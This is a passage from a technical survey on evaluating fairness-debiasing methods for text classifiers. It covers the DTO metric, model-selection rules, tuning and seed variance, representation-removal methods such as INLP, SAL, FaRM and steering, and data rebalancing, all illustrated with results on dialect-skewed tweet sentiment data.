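*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, by Han and colleagues, reports an accuracy of 72.49 and a fairness of 60.79 for the unmitigated model on the 80/20 tweets. These scores are 27.51 and 39.21 points short of 100, so the model's DTO is √(27.51² + 39.21²) = 47.90.

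DTO gives equal weight to equal shortfalls in accuracy and fairness, and a one-point gain counts for more on whichever metric is further from 100. For this model, gaining one point of fairness lowers DTO by the same amount as gaining 1.4 points of accuracy. Someone choosing a classifier may weigh accuracy and fairness quite differently.

The position of the optimum matters too. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues used an earlier version of DTO that divides each score by the best one in the same table. The next table shows three versions of DTO, calculated from their Bios results for an unmitigated model and two models trained on rebalanced data.

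| | Unmitigated | Joint balance | Conditional balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3 | 74.7 | 79.4 |
| Fairness | 84.0 | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| DTO, relative to the best in the table | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.043 |
| DTO, optimum at 100 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| DTO, optimum at 100, squared accuracy shortfall counted twice | 29.7 | 36.5 | 30.7 |

Joint balance scores slightly better than the unmitigated model in the first version and clearly worse in the second. Counting the squared accuracy shortfall twice puts the unmitigated model first. Another drawback of the first version is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the table. The unmitigated model has a DTO of 0.093 in this table and 0.110 in the same paper's longer table, which includes fairer models.

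*Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) uses a combined score that gives a weight of one half to accuracy, a quarter to the TPR gap and an eighth to each of two leakage measures. These weights are still arbitrary, but because the paper states them, readers can try others.

### How the selection rule changes the winner

Most debiasing methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, such as the number of directions INLP removes. *Fair Enough* compares INLP with three versions of adversarial training, abbreviated ADV, DADV and A-ADV, under seven rules for choosing this setting. The researchers applied each rule to a development set, reserved for such choices, and then calculated DTO on the test set. Four of the rules are enough to make each method the winner once:

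| Rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness with at most 10 points less accuracy than the unmitigated model | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Han and colleagues propose comparing methods across their full range of settings instead of comparing selected models. They plot the best fairness a method achieves at each level of accuracy and measure the area under the curve. DADV leads narrowly with 44.5, followed by A-ADV with 44.0, ADV with 43.6 and INLP with 39.8. This measure doesn't require a rule for picking models, but it includes settings that nobody would use, so they suggest limiting it to acceptable levels of accuracy or fairness.

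*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) sets out its rule for picking a model in advance. It considers only settings that no other setting beats on both prediction error and gender disparity. Among those with an error within a fixed tolerance, it picks the one with the lowest disparity, then retrains the model and tests it once. The tolerance is an explicit value judgement about how much error to accept.

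Using different selection rules for different methods makes a comparison harder to interpret. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) picks models for its own method and one competitor by the area under the trade-off curve, but picks models for two other competitors by their loss, the error measure that training minimises. For one of these two, computing the curve after every pass would have taken too much computation. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the selection rule.

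### The make-up of the development set

Accuracy on a development set drawn at random from skewed training data favours models that rely on the group. In the tweet model at a ratio of 0.8, choosing by this accuracy would mean picking a classifier that uses dialect over one that ignores it, even though the one that uses dialect does worse on the balanced test set.

A balanced development set avoids this problem but gives researchers information about the test set. They can choose the settings that work best when label and group are uncorrelated, as they are in the test set. Han and colleagues tuned their methods on a balanced set of 8,000 tweets. Someone with only skewed data and no group labels could not do this, so the results show what the methods can achieve with balanced development data.

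Group labels matter more than equal cell sizes, because researchers who have the labels can average accuracy across the cells of a skewed development set, just as they can with a skewed test set.

*Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar remedy. Of the four earlier studies it summarises, three didn't specify how they chose their settings, and the fourth rebalanced its validation set (another name for a development set). The paper proposes keeping the validation set skewed and computing accuracy separately for images that follow the training correlation and images that go against it. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either one is low.

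The next table compares selecting models by ordinary accuracy with selecting them by this score. It gives accuracy on an unbiased test set, averaged over nine methods including ordinary training. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit is correlated with which digit it is. In Waterbirds, the background is correlated with the type of bird.

| Training images that go against the correlation | Colored MNIST, ordinary accuracy | Colored MNIST, harmonic mean | Waterbirds, ordinary accuracy | Waterbirds, harmonic mean |
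|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32.0% | 41.3% | 60.8% | 66.4% |
| 5% | 81.3% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 72.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 76.6% | 78.1% |

The selection rule matters most when the skew is extreme, so it can change the shape of the curve of accuracy against skew. On Colored MNIST, accuracy falls by 59 points between the weakest and strongest skew when models are chosen on skewed validation data, and by 50 under the other rule. Part of the larger drop therefore comes from how the models were chosen rather than from the skewed training data.

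Reusing any development set many times can also make the selected model look fairer than it is. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) points out that a search over settings measures fairness repeatedly on the same data, and it uses additional datasets for tuning. Suppose 60 settings have the same true gap in one class, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.014, about right for 8,000 balanced tweets. The best of the 60 will then look about 0.03 fairer than it is. The effect is smaller when every setting is measured on the same tweets, because the errors are partly shared, but only evaluation on untouched test data can remove it.

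### Tuning budgets and robustness

Han and colleagues searched more settings for some methods than for others. They ran 60 trials for each of two adversarial methods and 40 for each of three methods that equalise losses or adjust the sampling of groups. They ran none for the unmitigated model or for two methods that rebalance the data, because these have no extra settings to tune.

Ordinary models also have settings, such as the learning rate, that can affect fairness. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) searched optimisers, learning rates and other settings separately for every method and dataset, using more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. The choice of optimiser consistently affected the balance between fairness and accuracy, even without debiasing. Researchers should therefore tune the baseline as well as the debiasing method.

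*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found no evidence of settings that are fair or unfair everywhere, so researchers can't assume that settings that were fair on one dataset will be fair on another. This is a good reason to tune again, but in a sweep, tuning again at every ratio can make a method look more robust than it is.

An extreme example applies a hypothetical debiasing method to the tweet model. The method's only setting is the fixed amount by which it moves the classifier's two thresholds in opposite directions. The table gives the size of the TPR gap.

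| Training ratio | No debiasing | Correction chosen at 0.8 and kept | Correction chosen afresh at each ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.334 | 0.642 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.334 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.205 | 0.130 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.334 | 0 | 0 |

The method appears completely unaffected by the training ratio when it is retuned for each one, but with one fixed correction it does more harm than good at ratios of 0.6 and below. All of its apparent robustness therefore comes from the search. A method that calculates its weights from the cell sizes adjusts to each ratio without any search.

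Han and colleagues concluded that most methods were robust to different degrees of skew "using the proposed model selection approach". If the search was rerun at every ratio, their flat curves reflect both the method and the search. Repeating the sweep with the settings fixed at those chosen for 0.8 would separate the two effects. Tuning at each ratio is the more realistic test for a developer who has suitable development data, while fixed settings are more realistic for one who doesn't know how the data will change.

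### Random seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models, and fairness usually varies more than accuracy. For the unmitigated model on the 80/20 tweets, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.18 points for accuracy and 1.12 for fairness. Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in most of the tabular and image data in *FFB*, a benchmark based on 45,079 runs. When they trained ordinary models to predict income from census data, with gender as the group, accuracy was 85.4% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over ten runs. The difference in equalized odds was 14.2 with a standard deviation of 3.1.

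Small differences in DTO between methods therefore mean little. On the 80/20 tweets, the five debiasing methods with the lowest DTO were within 0.45 of each other. Adversarial training was one of the five, and a change of one standard deviation in its fairness alone would move its DTO by about 0.6.

Every method also needs the same rule for choosing settings across seeds. *fairlib* (2022), which describes a software library for these experiments, notes that choosing INLP's setting separately for each seed may be unfair when the other methods use one setting for all seeds.

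*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses the bootstrap to estimate how much results depend on which examples the researchers happened to collect, which varying the seed doesn't show. It repeatedly resamples the data, trains and validates a model on each resample, and uses the spread of accuracy and fairness to choose between methods or settings. It also suggests a score that treats falling short of the required fairness differently from exceeding it.

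### Summarising a whole sweep

Plotting each score against the training ratio, with a band showing the variation between seeds, loses the least information. Comparing many methods usually requires a single number as well. Landeiro and Culotta used the standard deviation across settings, which is low for any method that performs consistently, even if it performs badly.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, fit a straight line instead. Using the clinical notes described earlier, they fixed the training distribution, varied the prevalence ratio in the test set and regressed the area under the precision-recall curve on the logarithm of that ratio. This area summarises how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A slope of zero means that performance has no overall upward or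 downward trend as the ratio changes.

When 20% of the notes were positive, the slope with text representations from the language model Sentence-BERT had a magnitude of 0.035. Landeiro and Culotta's correction, which averages predictions over the possible groups, reduced it to 0.005. Without the correction, the slope in this setting was 0.016 for simple word features and 0.012 for the much larger model Llama 2. However, the slope does not measure the level of performance. The study also covered hate speech, and on one of its two datasets the language models scored higher than the word features.

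A fitted line can also miss a strong effect if the sweep includes reversed correlations. In the tweet model, the RMS gap is 0.334 at a ratio of 0.2, falls to zero at 0.5 and rises back to 0.334 at 0.8. The best straight line through the seven ratios from 0.2 to 0.8 is flat, although the classifier is highly sensitive to the skew. Fitting the signed gap for happy tweets avoids this problem because that gap rises by about 0.11 for every 0.1 increase in the ratio. The mean and worst gaps over the sweep should accompany the slope, because a method with a constant gap of 0.30 would also have a slope of zero.

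## Testing methods that remove group information from representations

A classifier can't use a tweet's dialect if the tweet's numerical representation contains no information about it. Several debiasing methods therefore try to remove group information from the representation. Some change how the encoder is trained, while others edit only its output. In most published sweeps, these methods lose more accuracy as the training ratio p moves away from 0.5, because the features that reveal dialect then also help to predict sentiment.

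### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to predict the group from the representation. Elazar and Goldberg trained three networks together. An encoder turns the tweet into a vector, a classifier predicts sentiment from the vector, and the adversary predicts dialect from the same vector. The encoder is trained to minimise

sentiment loss − λ × dialect loss,

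so its objective improves when the sentiment classifier does well and the adversary does badly. The setting λ controls how much the adversary counts. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary makes this possible in a single training run. It passes the vector on unchanged but multiplies the training signal that flows back to the encoder by −λ.

On balanced data, the method seemed to work, because the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same tweets. It identified the dialect 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The adversary's chance-level accuracy shows only that this particular adversary could not identify the dialect, and it keeps changing during training, whereas the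 attacker learns from a fixed encoder.

Memorisation does not explain the difference, since attackers could also recover dialect from the encoder's own training tweets. Rare words may partly explain it. The tweets whose dialect the attackers consistently recognised contained rarer words than the tweets on which they disagreed, and the encoder had few examples from which to learn to hide such words.

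Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment on 80/20 data:

| | Accuracy, balanced | Leakage, balanced | Accuracy, 80/20 | Leakage, 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 67.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| One adversary | 64.7% | 56.0% | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| Five adversaries | 63.8% | 54.8% | 71.5% | 58.6% |

Training on the skewed data left more dialect information in the representation under every setting. Giving the single adversary a larger network raised leakage on the 80/20 data from 64% to 69%, and setting λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%.

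The drops in accuracy on 80/20 data are hard to interpret because the test tweets were probably skewed too, so a model that stopped using dialect would score lower. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han and colleagues used a balanced test set, on which adversarial training raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.3% and narrowed the TPR gap. Their variant uses three adversaries and a penalty that pushes them to detect dialect in different ways. It reached 74.5% accuracy, with an RMS gap of 0.18 compared with 0.41 for the unmitigated model.

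### Removing directions with INLP and SAL

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, edits the vectors after the encoder has been trained:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict dialect from the vectors. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction w.
2. Subtract each vector's component along that direction: x′ = x − (w·x)w.
3. Train a new dialect classifier on the edited vectors and repeat.
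4. After a chosen number of rounds, retrain the final layer to predict sentiment from what remains.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because many directions each carry a little information about the group. When the group has two values, each round removes one dimension. For biographies encoded by BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds, removing 300 of the 768 dimensions.

INLP protects only against linear classifiers. On word vectors, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

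*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds the directions to remove in one calculation. SAL computes the covariance between each coordinate of the vectors and the group label, uses a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly they vary with the group, and discards the top k. On the tweets, this took 0.37 seconds, compared with 100 minutes for INLP.

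With two groups and centred data, only one direction covaries with the group: the difference between the groups' average vectors. But in the published results, removing one direction changes little and removing two has a clear effect. This is probably because the vectors were not centred, so the top direction mostly reflected the average tweet and the second reflected the dialect difference.

### Rate-distortion debiasing and affine steering

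Fairness-aware rate maximization (FaRM), the method of *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, trains a network to transform the vectors so that each group's vectors become as varied as possible. It measures variety by the number of bits needed to store a vector to within a precision ε:

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²) C),

where d is the number of dimensions and C is the average of xxᵀ over the vectors. Take vectors of length 1 in two dimensions, with ε² = 0.5. If they all point the same way, R is 1.16 bits. If they spread evenly in all directions, it is 1.58.

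One version of FaRM, which doesn't use the sentiment labels, maximises the bits per vector within each dialect plus the bits per vector across all tweets, while holding the vectors' lengths fixed. When each dialect's vectors spread in every direction, the two sets overlap and are hard to tell apart. A second version trains the sentiment classifier at the same time and maximises the bits per vector within each dialect minus the bits per vector across all tweets, to make the dialects overlap.

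Affine steering moves one group's vectors onto the other's. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, proved that the smallest change that equalises the two averages is to add the same vector to every member of one group:

x′ = x + (average AAE vector − average SAE vector), for SAE tweets only.

Another version also stretches and rotates the SAE vectors so that both groups have the same covariance matrix. Because the group of a new text is normally unknown, a small neural network first predicts it, and steering changes only the vectors of texts assigned to the source group.

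### Why correlation makes removal costly

Adding a second feature to the earlier tweet model shows the problem. The first feature, s, still measures how cheerful the wording is, with a mean of +1 for happy tweets and −1 for sad ones. The second, v, measures how typical of AAE the wording is, with a mean of +1 in AAE and −1 in SAE. Within each cell, the two features are independent and each has variance 1. A threshold on v classifies dialect correctly 84% of the time, about as often as Elazar and Goldberg's classifier did.

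Let r = 2p − 1 be the correlation between sentiment and dialect. When p is above 0.5, most AAE tweets are happy. The average AAE tweet has sentiment s = r and dialect v = 1, and the average SAE tweet has s = −r and v = −1, so the line between the averages points in the direction (r, 1). At p = 0.5, this direction is (0, 1), which represents only dialect. At p = 0.8, it is (0.6, 1), which also includes sentiment.

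A method that equalises the two averages has to remove this direction. The only linear score left is s − rv, which counts AAE wording as a sign of sadness. At p = 0.8, the mean score is 0.4 for happy AAE tweets and 1.6 for happy SAE tweets, each with a standard deviation of 1.17. The true positive rates are therefore Φ(0.4/1.17) = 0.63 and Φ(1.6/1.17) = 0.92.

The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set and the TPR gap for happy tweets, which is the TPR for AAE minus the TPR for SAE. The model without removal is a linear classifier fitted by least squares.

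| Training ratio p | No removal | Dialect removed overall | Dialect removed within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.1%, gap 0 | 84.1%, gap 0 | 84.1%, gap 0 |
| 0.6 | 83.9%, gap 0.05 | 83.2%, gap −0.10 | 84.1%, gap 0 |
| 0.7 | 83.0%, gap 0.11 | 80.7%, gap −0.19 | 84.1%, gap 0 |
| 0.8 | 81.2%, gap 0.18 | 77.5%, gap −0.28 | 84.1%, gap 0 |

Removing dialect overall costs accuracy and reverses the gap, which ends up larger than before.

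The loss depends on the angle between the two directions. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) states that removing one direction leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of another, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. In the tweet model, the sentiment direction keeps 96% of its squared length at p = 0.6 and 74% at p = 0.8. The loss is greater when the group is hard to recognise. If the means of v are ±0.5, so that dialect is recognisable only 69% of the time, the sentiment direction keeps 41% at p = 0.8 and accuracy falls to 72%.

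A different projection can remove the dialect direction without shortening the sentiment direction. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, derive the projection that exactly preserves the vectors' covariance with the target label and otherwise changes the vectors as little as possible. But they also prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after any two projections that remove the same directions. The new projection preserves the sentiment signal, but the noise grows with it. The projection can help if the classifier is regularised or can't be retrained.

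Nonlinear methods also face a limit. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove group information gradually to keep nonlinear attackers from recovering it, and track how much task information each stage loses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers guarantees of nonlinear removal by training a network to reconstruct the input from a group label and a representation independent of the group.

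If a method removed all dialect information from representations of the 80/20 data, any classifier using those representations would label the same share of AAE and SAE tweets happy. Since 80% of the AAE tweets and 20% of the SAE tweets are happy, the classifier would get at least 30% of the training tweets wrong. When the shares are p and 1 − p, with p above ½, the minimum error is p − ½. This minimum applies to every architecture, because it follows from requiring predictions to be independent of dialect in data where sentiment and dialect are correlated.

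Partial removal can work better than complete removal. In the tweet model, removing a little dialect information cancels the classifier's reliance on dialect, and removing more overcorrects. Han and colleagues saw a similar pattern with adversarial training: as λ rose from 0.01 to about 1, the gaps shrank and accuracy rose, but above about 16 the model became more biased. Overcorrection would explain this, although a very large λ can also make training unstable.

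### Removing the group within each class

The solution is to compare AAE tweets only with SAE tweets of the same sentiment. Among happy tweets, both groups have an average s of 1, while the average v is 1 for AAE tweets and −1 for SAE tweets. The averages differ only in dialect at every training ratio, so removing this difference leaves the sentiment feature intact, as the last column of the table shows.

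*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when class and group labels are correlated, no method can equalise the groups' averages both overall and within each class if it keeps any linear information about the task. The balanced design allows a short proof. Suppose that after removal, both dialects have the same average vector h for happy tweets and the same average vector g for sad tweets. The average AAE vector is then ph + (1 − p)g and the average SAE vector is (1 − p)h + pg. Their difference is (2p − 1)(h − g), which is zero only if p = 0.5 or if happy and sad tweets have the same average.

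Within-class removal therefore leaves the dialects distinguishable by sentiment, so an attacker on skewed data can still guess that a happy tweet is in AAE. He et al. call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is the information about the group that the vectors contain beyond what the task label provides. In the balanced design, knowing only the label gives an AUC of p for predicting the group, or 0.8 on 80/20 data. An attacker with a higher AUC has found conditional leakage, but a lower AUC does not rule it out.

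He and colleagues tested this with four image encoders on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. They used LEACE, a 2023 method that equalises the groups' overall averages with the smallest possible change to the vectors. Conditional leakage remained in all four encoders. The results of overall and within-class audits differed more when the attributes were more strongly associated.

Their own version, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each class. On chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, a linear classifier regained most of the diagnostic accuracy it had lost with LEACE, and conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. On the photographs, the benefit was concentrated in strongly associated pairs. That fits the geometry, although the pairs also differ in other ways.

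Ravfogel and colleagues had already built a similar remedy into INLP. In each round of their tweet and biography experiments, they trained the group classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class. Accuracy still fell sharply on skewed data, so correlation must also lower accuracy in another way.

The classifier may have already mixed the sentiment and dialect signals. INLP operated on a hidden layer trained to predict sentiment from skewed tweets. In the extreme case, such a layer outputs a single score that combines cheerful wording with AAE wording. Happy and sad tweets then differ along the same line as AAE and SAE tweets of the same sentiment, so removing dialect removes the whole score, including sentiment. A real hidden layer keeps more than one score, but training pushes it toward this extreme.

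### Results of the sweeps

Each entry gives accuracy and the TPR gap. The test set was probably matched to the training ratio in the first row and balanced in the others.

| Method and source | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues | 75%, 0.16 | 74%, 0.22 | 66%, 0.24 | 67%, 0.15 |
| INLP, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi | 75.1%, 0.12 | 73.1%, 0.18 | 69.2%, 0.16 | 64.5%, 0.16 |
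| FaRM, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi | 74.8%, 0.09 | 73.2%, 0.10 | 67.3%, 0.12 | 63.5%, 0.14 |
| INLP, Shao and colleagues | 76%, 0.12 | 75%, 0.19 | 74%, 0.26 | 52%, 0.01 |
| SAL, one direction, Shao and colleagues | 76%, 0.14 | 75%, 0.22 | 74%, 0.31 | 72%, 0.36 |
| SAL, two directions, Shao and colleagues | 76%, 0.11 | 75%, 0.09 | 74%, 0.11 | 72%, 0.18 |

FaRM and INLP reduce the gap at every ratio, but at 0.7 and 0.8 they also lose a lot of accuracy. A method that only stopped the classifier from using dialect would keep accuracy near 75% on a balanced test set. FaRM loses about 12 points at 0.8, so it must also have removed a good deal of information about sentiment. On DTO, which combines the shortfalls in accuracy and fairness, FaRM beats INLP at 0.6 (28.6 against 32.4 in the same paper) but not at 0.8 (39.1 against 38.9).

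FaRM also removes dialect information unevenly across the sweep. A nonlinear classifier recovered the dialect from FaRM's vectors 54% of the time at 0.5, 70% at 0.6, 69% at 0.7 and 52% at 0.8. The TPR gap rises steadily over the same range, so differences in leakage don't explain the rise. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tested the version of FaRM that uses sentiment labels on a single training set, with BERT as the encoder. It removed nearly all dialect information but left the TPR gap at 0.14, the same as for ordinary training.

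SAL with two directions has the best results in the table. Its accuracy matches the unmitigated model's at every ratio, and at a ratio of 0.8 it reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.18. It may stay accurate because it removes so few directions, since the tweet model predicts a loss of only about 4 points from removing one. The published gaps are unsigned, so the remaining 0.18 could be bias that SAL missed or a gap in the opposite direction caused by overcorrection. A nonlinear version of SAL, tested only at 0.5, reduced the gap by at most 0.03.

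Singh and colleagues tested the most ratios, ten from 0.5 to 0.95. They represented tweets as vectors from the language model Llama 2 and steered the vectors of SAE tweets toward AAE. The table shows six of the ten ratios.

| Training ratio p | No steering | Averages matched | Averages and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.5%, 0.064 | 84.5%, 0.047 | 83.8%, 0.048 |
| 0.6 | 86.5%, 0.078 | 85.3%, 0.041 | 84.7%, 0.032 |
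| 0.7 | 86.3%, 0.113 | 79.9%, 0.024 | 79.8%, 0.030 |
| 0.8 | 88.1%, 0.134 | 73.6%, 0.021 | 73.4%, 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 89.8%, 0.165 | 69.5%, 0.043 | 68.7%, 0.038 |
| 0.95 | 90.7%, 0.193 | 64.7%, 0.069 | 64.7%, 0.086 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Some figures for the same experiment are lower in the main text, such as 75.9% instead of 84.5% without steering at 0.5.

Singh and colleagues conclude that steering completely removes the classifier's dependence on the skew and has a moderate effect on accuracy. The gaps do stay small, though they are larger at a ratio of 0.95 than at 0.8. But accuracy falls by as much as 26 points at high ratios, which is more than moderate. Part of that loss is harmless, because accuracy without steering rises with the ratio, which suggests that the test set has the same skew as the training data and that using dialect therefore helps. But a classifier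 that ignored only dialect would score about 84.5% at any ratio, so steering at 0.95 has also removed information about sentiment that was worth about 20 points of accuracy.

The tweet model may explain the lost accuracy. At a ratio of 0.8, the average AAE tweet is 1.2 units of s happier than the average SAE tweet. Steering therefore moves every sad SAE tweet 1.2 units toward happiness, which is more than half the 2 units between the class means. The model explains the gap much less well, since it predicts a reversed gap of 0.29 and the measured one was only 0.02. Steering was probably incomplete, because an accuracy of 73.6% is higher than the 70% that complete removal would allow on 80/20 data.

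Biographies provide a less controlled test because the share of women varies naturally between professions. With BERT vectors, INLP reduced the correlation between a profession's share of women and its TPR gap from 0.88 to 0.47. The RMS gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Why INLP's results at 0.8 disagree

Five papers report INLP's accuracy on tweets at a training ratio of 0.8, and the results range from near chance to slightly better than no debiasing.

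| Source | Test set | Without INLP | With INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Probably 80/20 | 84% | 67% |
| The same, converted | Balanced | 70.5% | 62.5% |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi | Probably balanced | 71.9% | 64.5% |
| Han and colleagues, *Diverse Adversaries* | Balanced | 71.6% | 68.5% |
| Han and colleagues, *Systematic Evaluation* | Balanced | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| Shao and colleagues | Balanced | 72% | 52% |

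Much of the difference between the first two papers comes from their test sets. The converted row subtracts 0.3 times the TPR gap from accuracy on 80/20 data, using the formula from the comparison of test sets. INLP then lowers accuracy by 8 points instead of 17, close to the 7.4 points that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found. The conversion assumes that the remaining gap still favours the large cells.

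The two studies also applied INLP to different layers. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the hidden layer of the trained sentiment classifier and then retrained a linear layer. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi edited the output of DeepMoji, which had never been trained on the skewed sentiment labels, and trained a nonlinear classifier on the result. INLP reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both studies, which suggests that the choice of layer is not the main reason for the drop.

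The number of rounds probably matters more. Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice "somehow arbitrary". They report in their appendix that, at a ratio of 0.8, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap but barely reduced accuracy, and that later rounds reduced both further. The 67% accuracy in their main results is 17 points below that of the unmitigated model, so it probably comes from a later round. Stopping earlier would have given a much more accurate classifier with a somewhat larger gap.

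A sharp drop of this kind could also explain the 52% that Shao and colleagues obtained with the original code. In their experiments, INLP did not lower accuracy at 0.5, lowered it by at most a point at 0.6 and 0.7, and lowered it by 20 points at 0.8. Having too few examples can also cause a collapse. When they gave INLP only 5,000 tweets with dialect labels, accuracy fell to between 57% and 59% at all four ratios. DeepMoji's vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and with few examples a linear classifier can find many directions that separate the dialects by coincidence, which INLP then removes as well. Their paper gives the size of the full training set as 10,000 tweets in one place and 100,000 in another, so it is unclear how much a shortage of examples affected the main result.

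The rule for choosing a model can keep such a collapse out of the published table. In *Systematic Evaluation*, Han and colleagues selected settings on a balanced development set. A classifier with 52% accuracy and a gap of 0.01 has a DTO of 48.0, slightly worse than the unmitigated model's 47.9, so selecting by DTO would choose almost any earlier round instead.

The figures at 0.8 therefore come from different stopping points as well as different implementations. Reporting accuracy and the signed gap after every round at each training ratio would show whether a stronger correlation makes INLP's accuracy drop sooner or only makes the drop larger.

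## Testing methods that rebalance data or equalise losses

An ordinary classifier learns to use dialect because doing so lowers its average error on the training tweets, which depends mostly on the two large cells. Some debiasing methods therefore change how much each cell counts in training rather than changing the representation. Downsampling and reweighting set each cell's influence based on its size. FairBatch and the equal-opportunity losses adjust that influence during training, based on how well the model performs on each cell.

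### Downsampling and reweighting

Let n(y, z) be the number of examples in a cell, L(y, z) the model's average loss on them and N the size of the training set. Ordinary training minimises

L = Σ [n(y, z)/N] × L(y, z), summed over the cells.

On 80/20 tweets, the happy AAE cell therefore counts four times as much as the happy SAE cell. Joint balance gives all cells the same influence. With C classes and G groups, it minimises

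Σ L(y, z) / (C × G).

Conditional balance equalises the groups within each class but keeps the class's share of the data, n(y)/N:

Σ [n(y)/N] × L(y, z) / G.

Downsampling reaches either target by discarding examples from the larger cells. Reweighting keeps every example and multiplies its loss by a weight, which for joint balance is N / (C × G × n(y, z)). For 100,000 tweets at a training ratio of 0.8, this gives:

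| Cell | Tweets | Weight | Weighted total | Tweets kept by downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy AAE | 40,000 | 0.625 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Happy SAE | 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Sad AAE | 10,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Sad SAE | 40,000 | 0.625 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

Unequal weights make an average less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here it is

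100,000² / (80,000 × 0.625² + 20,000 × 2.5²) = 64,000,

compared with the 40,000 tweets that downsampling keeps. For ratios of 0.5 and above, the two figures are 4p(1 − p)N and 2(1 − p)N, so reweighting is ahead by a factor of 2p, which is never more than two. Neither method adds information about the small cells, which still have 10,000 tweets each.

The difference is much larger on the Bios biographies. Downsampling to joint balance leaves about 5,000 of the 257,000 training examples, while reweighting has an effective sample size of about 41,000. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues measured an accuracy of 66.1% with downsampling and 74.7% with reweighting. Under conditional balance, however, downsampling did better despite having far less data (37,000 biographies against an effective 204,000). Its accuracy was 79.4% and its RMS gap 0.097, compared with 75.7% and 0.139 for reweighting.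 *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that resampling can outperform reweighting when a model learns from small random batches, even though the two are statistically equivalent. That may explain the result, but nobody tested it on these data.

Adjusting cell sizes alone can't correct a gap that has another source, such as the one that remains on tweets at a ratio of 0.5. Giving the model the group as an input can help reduce such a gap if the data are balanced. Han and colleagues built a network with a separate encoder for each dialect. Trained on 80/20 tweets, it had a gap of 0.65, about twice that of the ordinary network. After downsampling, its gap was 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary network. However, this network needs the dialect of every new tweet as an input.

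### FairBatch

Networks usually learn from small batches of examples. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, adjust the make-up of these batches after each pass through the data. Let u be the share of each batch that comes from happy SAE tweets. If half the tweets are happy, the share from happy AAE tweets is 0.5 − u. After each pass, the update is

u ← u + δ × sign[L(happy, SAE) − L(happy, AAE)],

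where δ is a small fixed step. The cell with the higher loss gets more room in the next batches.

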